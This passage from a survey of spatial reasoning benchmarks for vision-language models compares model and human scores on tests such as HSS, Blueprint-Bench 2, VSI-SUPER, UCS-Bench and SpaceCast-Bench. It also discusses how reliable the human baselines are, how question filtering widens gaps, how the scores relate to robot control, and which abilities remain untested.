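None of these parts measures the size of a room, and the scoring accepts a plan that is rotated or mirrored as a whole. A model could therefore swap left and right throughout an apartment without losing points. The tie with people is good evidence that Gemini 4 Carbon can work out how rooms connect, but little evidence that it can judge exact positions and angles, which models struggle with in other tests.

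Models have also improved quickly at spotting mistakes in furniture assembly. In a test that the research group Epoch AI tracks, a model must find the error in a photograph of IKEA furniture, such as a bracket that faces the wrong way. The best score rose from 28% in November 2025 to about 80% for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, according to gen-ai.news' *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now tell you exactly where you screwed up* (2026). The model is still too slow to guide someone while they work. The article gives no human score, so the result doesn't show how close the model is to human performance.

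The same problem applies to a November 2026 test of predictive spatial reasoning from Zhejiang University. The best of 21 models scored 58.0%, according to 雷峰网's *VLM 在预测性空间推理上的缺口还有多大？*, but without a human score it is hard to say whether that is good.

### Where is it still wide?

Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* presents 522 questions about things that a scene implies but does not directly show, such as which way the wind is blowing in a photograph of a flag, whether two more books would fit on a shelf, or from which side a traveler entered a painted landscape. The company built the test with Scale AI and published it in October 2026.

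| | All | Time | Space | Mind | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.1% | 97.0% | 94.9% | 89.1% | 89.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.6% | 58.2% | 53.6% | 46.1% | 55.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 46.6% | 55.2% | 45.8% | 36.4% | 47.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44.6% | 44.0% | 44.9% | 34.8% | 55.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 41.6% | 43.3% | 37.5% | 40.0% | 48.4% |

"Time" covers what happened before the scene and what will happen next. "Space" covers what fits, what is within reach and what someone else can see. "Mind" covers people's intentions and attention, and "context" covers patterns and unstated rules. The overall score therefore mixes spatial and social understanding, but GPT-6 Astra also scores about 40 points below people on space and on time separately.

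Answers are open-ended, and a response counts as correct only if it meets every point in a human-written rubric. This prevents models from scoring by guessing among options, but it makes the result depend on the rubric. In all six examples that Elorian published, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 gave the same wrong answer on all three attempts. The models may share a weakness, or some of the reference answers may be debatable. One question is whether the people around a parked aircraft are visitors or crew. The reference answer is "crew" because the access panels are open, but visitors could also walk around an aircraft with open panels.

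Scores on this test are rising too. GPT-6 Sol scored 31.2%, and its successor, GPT-6.1 Sol, scored 46.6%. The published results predate GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

### How good are the human figures?

The table shows how researchers obtained the human scores on five tests.

| Test | Model's score | People | Basis of the human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint-Bench 2 | 0.586 (Gemini 4 Carbon) | 0.586 | 12 of the 50 apartments |
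| VSI-Bench | 55.0% (GPT-5) | 79.2% | 400 questions, with unlimited time and replays |
| MindEdit-Bench | 34.6% (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) | 87.9% | Majority answer of three people |
| Time Puzzles | 55.3% (GPT-5, no tools) | 80% | One researcher, 30 puzzles, with a web browser |
| Video-Index | 79.3% (GPT-6 Astra, with tools) | 55.0% | Volunteers |

In the tie on Blueprint-Bench 2, the model's score is an average over 50 apartments and the human score is an average over only 12. People would score higher or lower on the full set depending on whether those 12 were harder or easier than the rest. The models also keep a notepad from one apartment to the next, so they have more chance to learn from experience than a person who sees only 12.

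A majority answer is usually more accurate than a typical person's answer. If three people are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, at least two of them are right 89.6% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2). By the same calculation, the 87.9% on MindEdit-Bench corresponds to about 78% for one person, which is still more than twice the best model's score.

The human score on Time Puzzles is weaker evidence. It comes from only 30 puzzles, so chance alone could move it by about 14 points in either direction, and only the researcher could look things up in this comparison.

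The human score on Video-Index may understate how well people answer questions about ordinary videos, because its builders kept some of the hardest questions from a very large collection. GPT-6 Astra outscores people on this benchmark but might not on a random sample of video questions.

### Do builders choose questions that models fail?

New benchmarks often show large gaps between models and people, partly because of how their builders select the questions. Suppose a model gets 80% of 1,000 draft questions right and people get 90%. If the builders keep only the 200 questions that the model missed, and people get 160 of those right, the gap grows from 10 points to 80. It grows further if the builders also drop questions that people got wrong, a common way to remove questions with bad answer keys.

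This kind of gap can also shrink quickly without any general improvement, because a new model with the same overall ability but different weaknesses would get many of the 200 questions right.

Video-Index used a similar filter, but it removed questions that small models could answer, so it affects the strongest models less directly. HSS may have used a looser filter, but it cannot have removed every question that earlier models could answer, because GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both score about 30% on it.

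Question filtering does not explain every large gap. A program generated most of VSI-Bench's questions from templates, and people still led the best model by 33 points in 2024. But even builders who don't filter questions choose which ability to test, and they have little reason to publish a new benchmark that models already pass. Recent benchmarks therefore probably make models look worse overall than a random sample of everyday spatial tasks would.

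### Do the scores predict what a robot can do?

Google DeepMind introduced ERQA in 2025 with its Gemini Robotics models to test the reasoning a robot needs. The benchmark's 400 multiple-choice questions cover scenes and movements relevant to robots, but a model can answer them without controlling a robot.

In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), models control a simulated humanoid robot with two three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. A model practices each of ten tasks five times, keeps only the notes and code it wrote, and then attempts the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

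GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. GPT-6.2 Astra never failed at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus or fitting a part onto a cart. In every navigation attempt, every model walked the robot to its goal without disturbing any packages. But the models got only five dishes into a dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none got any laundry into a washing machine. Locating objects probably doesn't explain the difference, since all of these tasks require it. Dishes and laundry also require a secure grip, and laundry changes shape as the robot handles it.

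RoboColiseum, a simulated robot test from October 2026, separates spatial understanding from manipulation. According to 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, four general-purpose models beat specialized robot-control models on spatial understanding, but all four lost to a specialized model called Paimon on tasks such as opening doors and pouring. One model recognized a pot but gripped it badly, then lifted it with both hands once the prompt told it to hold the handles.

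The system also performed better when it had a record of its earlier actions. With the record, it put blocks into a box in all four layouts tested. Without the record, it succeeded in two, and in the other two it picked up the block but kept repeating the same failed attempt to place it. A benchmark of separate questions would not show this weakness.

Model rankings can also change between tests. Gemini 4 Argon scored higher than Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on Blueprint-Bench 2, but it had the lowest overall score of the four models in RoboColiseum. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but this is a reason not to choose a model for a robot by its floor-plan score.

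The same model, with the same benchmark scores, can succeed or fail at controlling a robot depending on the software between them. Anthropic found in 2026 that models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, but could complete real navigation and manipulation tasks when they supervised a controller that could already move the robot.

Some evidence suggests that spatial reasoning and robot control improve together. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, reports that people tried GPT-6 Astra on robots because it was good at 3D modeling. An OpenAI employee connected the model to a cheap robot arm, and after five attempts it painted a good picture of the Golden Gate Bridge.

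Tests on physical robots also show rapid gains. The robotics company XDOF tests models on 16 tasks with a two-armed robot, repeating each task 30 times. GPT-6 Astra averaged 19.6%, and two months later GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 41.2%, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model to tie a knot or spread out a T-shirt in this test. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that, on five robot benchmarks, the share of tasks on which the best system succeeded at least 80% of the time rose from 25% to 43% in the three months to November 2026.

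These gains do not show that better spatial reasoning caused better robot control, because the newer models may also be better at writing code, recovering from mistakes and using camera images, any of which could help a robot. Separating the causes would require scores for many models on both kinds of test and a measure of each model's general ability.

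## Which abilities do the benchmarks leave untested?

Papers that introduce a benchmark often include a table comparing it with earlier ones to show what it adds. These tables help to find untested abilities, but the researchers choose which benchmarks and features to compare, so an ability that looks untested in one table may be tested elsewhere.

### Which parts of STARK were new?

Quan and colleagues compared STARK with five earlier benchmarks, including STBench and the image benchmark Open3DVQA. In their table, only STARK covers tracking, asks for open-ended answers, lets models run code and includes "field analysis". Field analysis means estimating a quantity that varies by location, such as temperature, at places or times with no reading.

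Benchmarks before STARK used open-ended answers and let models run code. VSI-Bench, which the table leaves out, appeared in December 2024, about five months before STARK, and asked models to write numbers for counts, sizes and distances. SensorBench tested models that wrote code to process real sensor data.

It is less clear that benchmarks leave tracking untested. STI-Bench, from earlier in 2025, covers paths and speeds in videos, but the model only has to pick one of five options. STARK went further by requiring a position at every time step. It is no longer the only such test, since SpheraQA now requires the path of a moving sound.

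The claim about field analysis is the best supported. VSI-Bench, STI-Bench and SpheraQA test nothing like it, and the closest later test is probably ST-Bench, which links time series in a network. STARK also has items that combine the nine-intersection model with Allen's interval algebra, and Quan and colleagues knew of no earlier benchmark that tested both.

*Keep It in Mind* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) and *Lost on Campus* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also each include a table comparing benchmarks, in which only the paper's own benchmark has every listed feature.

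### How do surveys divide the field?

Liu and colleagues sort tests by the mental process they require instead of by the kind of input. They separate qualitative from quantitative questions, static from dynamic ones, and questions about an object's own parts and orientation (which way a chair faces) from questions about its relation to other things (whether the chair is next to a table). They stress gaps in the models rather than in the tests. Models can match words to parts of a flat picture but struggle to infer depth, volume and hidden objects from it.

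*How Far are VLMs from Visual Spatial Intelligence?* divides spatial reasoning into three levels. Perception covers the properties of a single object, such as its color or whether a door is open. Understanding covers relations between objects, motion and imagined viewpoints. Planning means using this information to choose a route or an action. In one planning task, the model watches a video of a walk along an indirect route and has to find a shortcut that the video never shows.

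This survey criticizes the benchmarks as well as the models, finding that each dataset covers only a narrow set of tasks. It combines nearly 20 of the datasets into a larger test with 23 tasks. However, the survey leaves out text-only tests and tests that supply 3D point clouds, so it cannot show how well researchers have covered sensor readings.

### Remembering a long video

*Cambrian-S* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduced VSI-SUPER, which joins room tours into videos of up to four hours. For its recall task, people used an image editor to add an out-of-place object, such as a teddy bear, to four frames of a tour. The model has to list the places where the object appeared, in order. In the counting task, the model has to count all the objects of one kind, such as chairs, across all the rooms.

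On hour-long videos, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 41.5% on four-option recall questions, where random guessing would score 25%. It scored 10.9% on counting, and its counts stayed small however many objects there were. It could not process the two-hour videos because they exceeded its limit of about a million tokens.

A much simpler program, described in *Solving Spatial Supersensing Without Spatial Supersensing* (Udandarao, Karthik and colleagues, 2025), does far better on recall. It uses a model that only matches pictures to text. The program checks each frame separately and keeps the four that best match the object. It then compares those frames with the places named in the answer options and picks the order that fits best. It scored 96.7% on hour-long videos and about 95% on four-hour ones. The recall task therefore mostly tests whether a system can find four unusual frames.

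Another weakness of the counting task is that its videos never return to a room. Yang, Huang and colleagues' own counting method splits a video wherever the picture changes unexpectedly, counts the objects in each part and adds the results. If a room has 5 chairs and the video shows it five times, it could report 25. Udandarao and colleagues tested this by repeating ten-minute videos up to five times, which does not change the number of different objects. The method's score fell from 42.0% to 0%.

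UCS-Bench, from Wang, Xiao and colleagues, tests whether models can account for the observer's own movement. If someone faces a lift and then turns around, the right answer to "Where is the lift?" becomes "behind you". The benchmark has 8,114 questions about more than 170 hours of first-person video, and a model may use only what the camera has recorded up to the time of the question. Annotators repeated some questions later in the same video and updated the answers.

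People scored 91.0%, and random guessing would score 25.7%. The best general-purpose model, InternVL3-38B, scored 49.2%, and GPT-5 scored 43.7%. On two-option questions about distance and whether the user could reach something, GPT-5 scored 55.4%, not much better than guessing. The researchers built a system that keeps a running map of the objects and the user's position, which raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score from 44.0% to 50.5%. They examined 500 of this system's failures and attributed 40% to losing track of objects and 23% to errors in the user's position relative to them.

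The commercial models received at most 50 frames, which can leave 51 seconds between frames in the group with the longest videos (42.8 minutes on average). More frames may not help much, though. *ChronoReplay* (2026) reports 45.33% for Qwen3-VL-8B with 128 frames, close to its original score with 64 frames.

### Outdoor scenes and poor images

Many spatial video benchmarks use indoor scans. Sun and colleagues describe an exception, OSI-Bench, whose questions cover distances and motion in videos filmed by pedestrians. Its geometry comes from sensor measurements.

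The pictures in most benchmarks are also clear and well lit. SpaceDG-Bench, by Zhou and colleagues, has 1,102 questions about indoor scenes, each with a clean version of the images and nine degraded ones. The researchers rendered all the versions from the same 3D reconstruction, so each question has the same correct answer in every version.

| Images | Gemini 3.1 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 63.1% | 80.4% |
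| Low light | 51.2% | 51.7% |
| Motion blur | 56.0% | 50.9% |
| Over-exposed | 63.3% | 55.8% |
| Water droplets | 53.8% | 69.0% |
| Average of all nine degraded versions | 56.7% | 59.5% |

With poor images, the gap between Gemini and people shrinks from 17.3 points to 2.8, mainly because people do much worse. GPT-5.4 scored 35.1% without any images, so part of a model's score does not depend on them.

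After training on similar images, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 66.1% on the degraded versions, up from 42.1% and above the human score. But the same software produced the training and test images, so this result does not show how well the model would perform in real fog or rain.

### Predicting the result of a move

SpaceCast-Bench, from Zhejiang University, mainly tests whether models can predict the result of a change to a room. Li, Su and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to fetch an envelope from under a book with a cup on top, and so needs to predict that the cup will move with the book. In 2,494 of the benchmark's 3,862 questions, the model sees a room before a change, reads a description of the change and has to work out the result. The other 1,368 are about the room as it is. The best of 21 models scored 58.0%, and people scored 87.2%.

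| Type of question | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Qwen3.7-Plus | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 67.1% | 63.8% | 23.8% |
| One object moves, turns or disappears | 45.3% | 43.2% | 27.0% |
| The whole room turns | 69.4% | 66.6% | 27.4% |

Questions about turning the whole room may be easier than those about one object because every object follows the same rule. The comparison is rough, since the whole-room questions ask only about directions, while the others also cover distance and visibility. A model that ignored the change would do poorly, because the relation stays the same in only 277 of the 2,494 questions that involve a change.

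The commercial models scored an average of 30.7 points higher when they also received the objects' positions, sizes and orientations as text, according to 雷峰网. This suggests that they mainly struggle to work out the original layout from pictures. Six models specially trained for spatial tasks scored between 25.7% and 29.1%, about the same as guessing.

Earlier benchmarks had partly covered such predictions, though Li, Su and colleagues call this the first benchmark to test them directly. MindEdit-Bench included questions about moved furniture three months earlier, and CLEVRER included "what if" questions about simulated collisions in 2020. The questions about whole-room turns and attached objects are more clearly new.

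### Walking across a campus

In Lost on Campus, a model has to act on what it sees. Zheng, Chen and colleagues filmed 15 places on a university campus and turned the videos into 3D scenes. The model receives a photograph of its goal and views to the front, left and right. It moves in steps of 1 metre, turns by 15° or 45°, and has to stop by itself when it reaches the goal.

The main test has 1,500 routes with starting points 5 to 25 metres from the goal. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, stopped within 5 metres of the goal on 49.6% of them and within 2.5 metres on 25.7%. The 5-metre limit is generous, since on the shortest routes the model starts barely outside it. Gemini came within 5 metres of the goal at some point on 67.7% of the routes, so it often reached the right area and then walked on. On 255 harder routes, all four models tested succeeded less than 10% of the time. Neither test included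 the strongest models of late 2026.

Models also had trouble working out where they were. Eight models averaged 39.6% when asked to find their own position or the goal on an overhead map, where guessing would score about 25%. Marking only the goal or only the model's position on the map given to Qwen3.5-27B raised its success rate within 2.5 metres by 1.3 points. Marking both, along with the model's heading, raised the rate by 11.3 points. This test used only 150 routes, but it is direct evidence that poor localization causes some of the failures.

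Zheng and colleagues say that earlier work left the ability to act largely untested, but their table lists ten earlier benchmarks in which a model moves through a scene, eight of them indoors. Of the two outdoor ones, EmbodiedCity uses a computer-generated city, and Touchdown allows movement only between fixed points in street photographs. Testing free movement through a realistic outdoor scene does seem to be new.

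### What do the benchmarks cover?

The table compares 13 benchmarks. "Options" means that a benchmark covers the ability only with multiple-choice questions. Localization here means finding a position, not just a direction or a distance.

| Benchmark | Input | Space | Time | Numeric answers | Localization | Tracking | Several sensors | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STBench (2024) | Coordinates | Yes | Yes | One task | No | No | No | No |
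| VSI-Bench (2024) | Video | Yes | Order only | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| STI-Bench (2025) | Video | Yes | Yes | Options | Options | Options | No | No |
| STARK (2025) | Sensor readings | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | One kind | Yes |
| SPAN (2025) | Text | No | Yes | Dates | No | No | No | Yes |
| VSI-SUPER (2025) | Video | Yes | Order only | Counts | No | No | No | No |
| Spatial Competence Benchmark (2026) | Mostly text | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
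| UCS-Bench (2026) | Video | Yes | Yes | No | No | Options | No | No |
| SpaceDG-Bench (2026) | Images | Yes | No | Some | No | No | No | No |
| SpaceCast-Bench (2026) | Images | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| LiDAR-Hallu (2026) | LiDAR | Yes | Yes | No | No | Options | No | No |
| SpheraQA (2026) | Sound | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | One kind | No |
| Lost on Campus (2026) | Rendered views | Yes | Yes | No | Options | No | No | No |

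Only STARK and SpheraQA require models to give positions and paths as numbers, and both use one kind of sensor at a time. NuScenes-QA provides data from two kinds of sensor but does not require models to give positions.

A simple test could show whether a model accounts for each sensor's accuracy when it combines readings from different kinds of sensors. Suppose a camera measures a cyclist's distance as 10 metres, with a typical error of 2 metres, and radar measures it as 12 metres, with a typical error of 0.5 metres. The radar reading should get a weight of 2² / (2² + 0.5²), or about 0.94, which gives an estimate of 11.9 metres. A model that takes the plain average would answer 11 metres.

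#### Several objects at once

STARK's tracking items have only one moving object, so a model never has to work out which reading belongs to which object. *SVCBench* (2026) comes closer to testing this. Some of its 1,000 questions about 406 videos ask how many different objects have appeared so far, so a model has to recognize an object it has already counted.

However, a model can count people correctly without tracking which person is which. If two people cross paths and the model swaps them, it still counts two. A stricter test would require the model to give each person's position before and after they cross. Computer vision researchers have long tested specialized tracking programs this way, but none of the 13 benchmarks tests language models this way.

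#### How sure is the model?

None of the 13 benchmarks gives credit for reporting uncertainty, although other tests may. This omission matters most when the input does not determine the answer. For example, STARK's proximity items require a single point even though the readings fit a region. The degraded images in SpaceDG-Bench would also suit a test of this ability, because a good model should become less confident as image quality falls.

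A benchmark could score uncertainty by asking a model for ranges that should contain the true value 90% of the time, then checking over many questions whether about 90% of them do. The score would also have to reward narrow ranges, or a model could do well by always answering "between 0 and 100 metres".

#### Changes over hours

VSI-SUPER, UCS-Bench and EgoLifeQA do little to test whether a model can track spatial relations that change over hours. According to Wang, Xiao and colleagues, VSI-SUPER's videos average 92 minutes, but the spatial relations in them stay the same. UCS-Bench includes changing relations, but its videos average 20 minutes. More than 40% of its questions concern something last seen over 30 seconds earlier, so they test memory, but mostly not over hours. EgoLifeQA's recordings average 44 hours, but it is not a test of spatial reasoning.

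Some other benchmarks also reveal a scene gradually. *OVO-S-Bench* (2026) describes OST-Bench, which has questions to answer as an agent explores indoor scenes, and ODV-Bench, which covers driving and includes predictions about moving objects. A test spanning hours might include a question about where someone left their keys that morning, after another person had moved them twice.

#### Acting on an estimate

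Many benchmarks, including SpatialWorld and the robot tests, now test action. They usually score only whether the model completed the task, which doesn't distinguish a wrong estimate from a bad decision based on a correct one. Lost on Campus also includes separate questions about the routes that models took. But a model may answer a multiple-choice question about its position correctly and still lose track of its position while walking. A benchmark could require the model to state its position before each step, then score both the stated position and the step.
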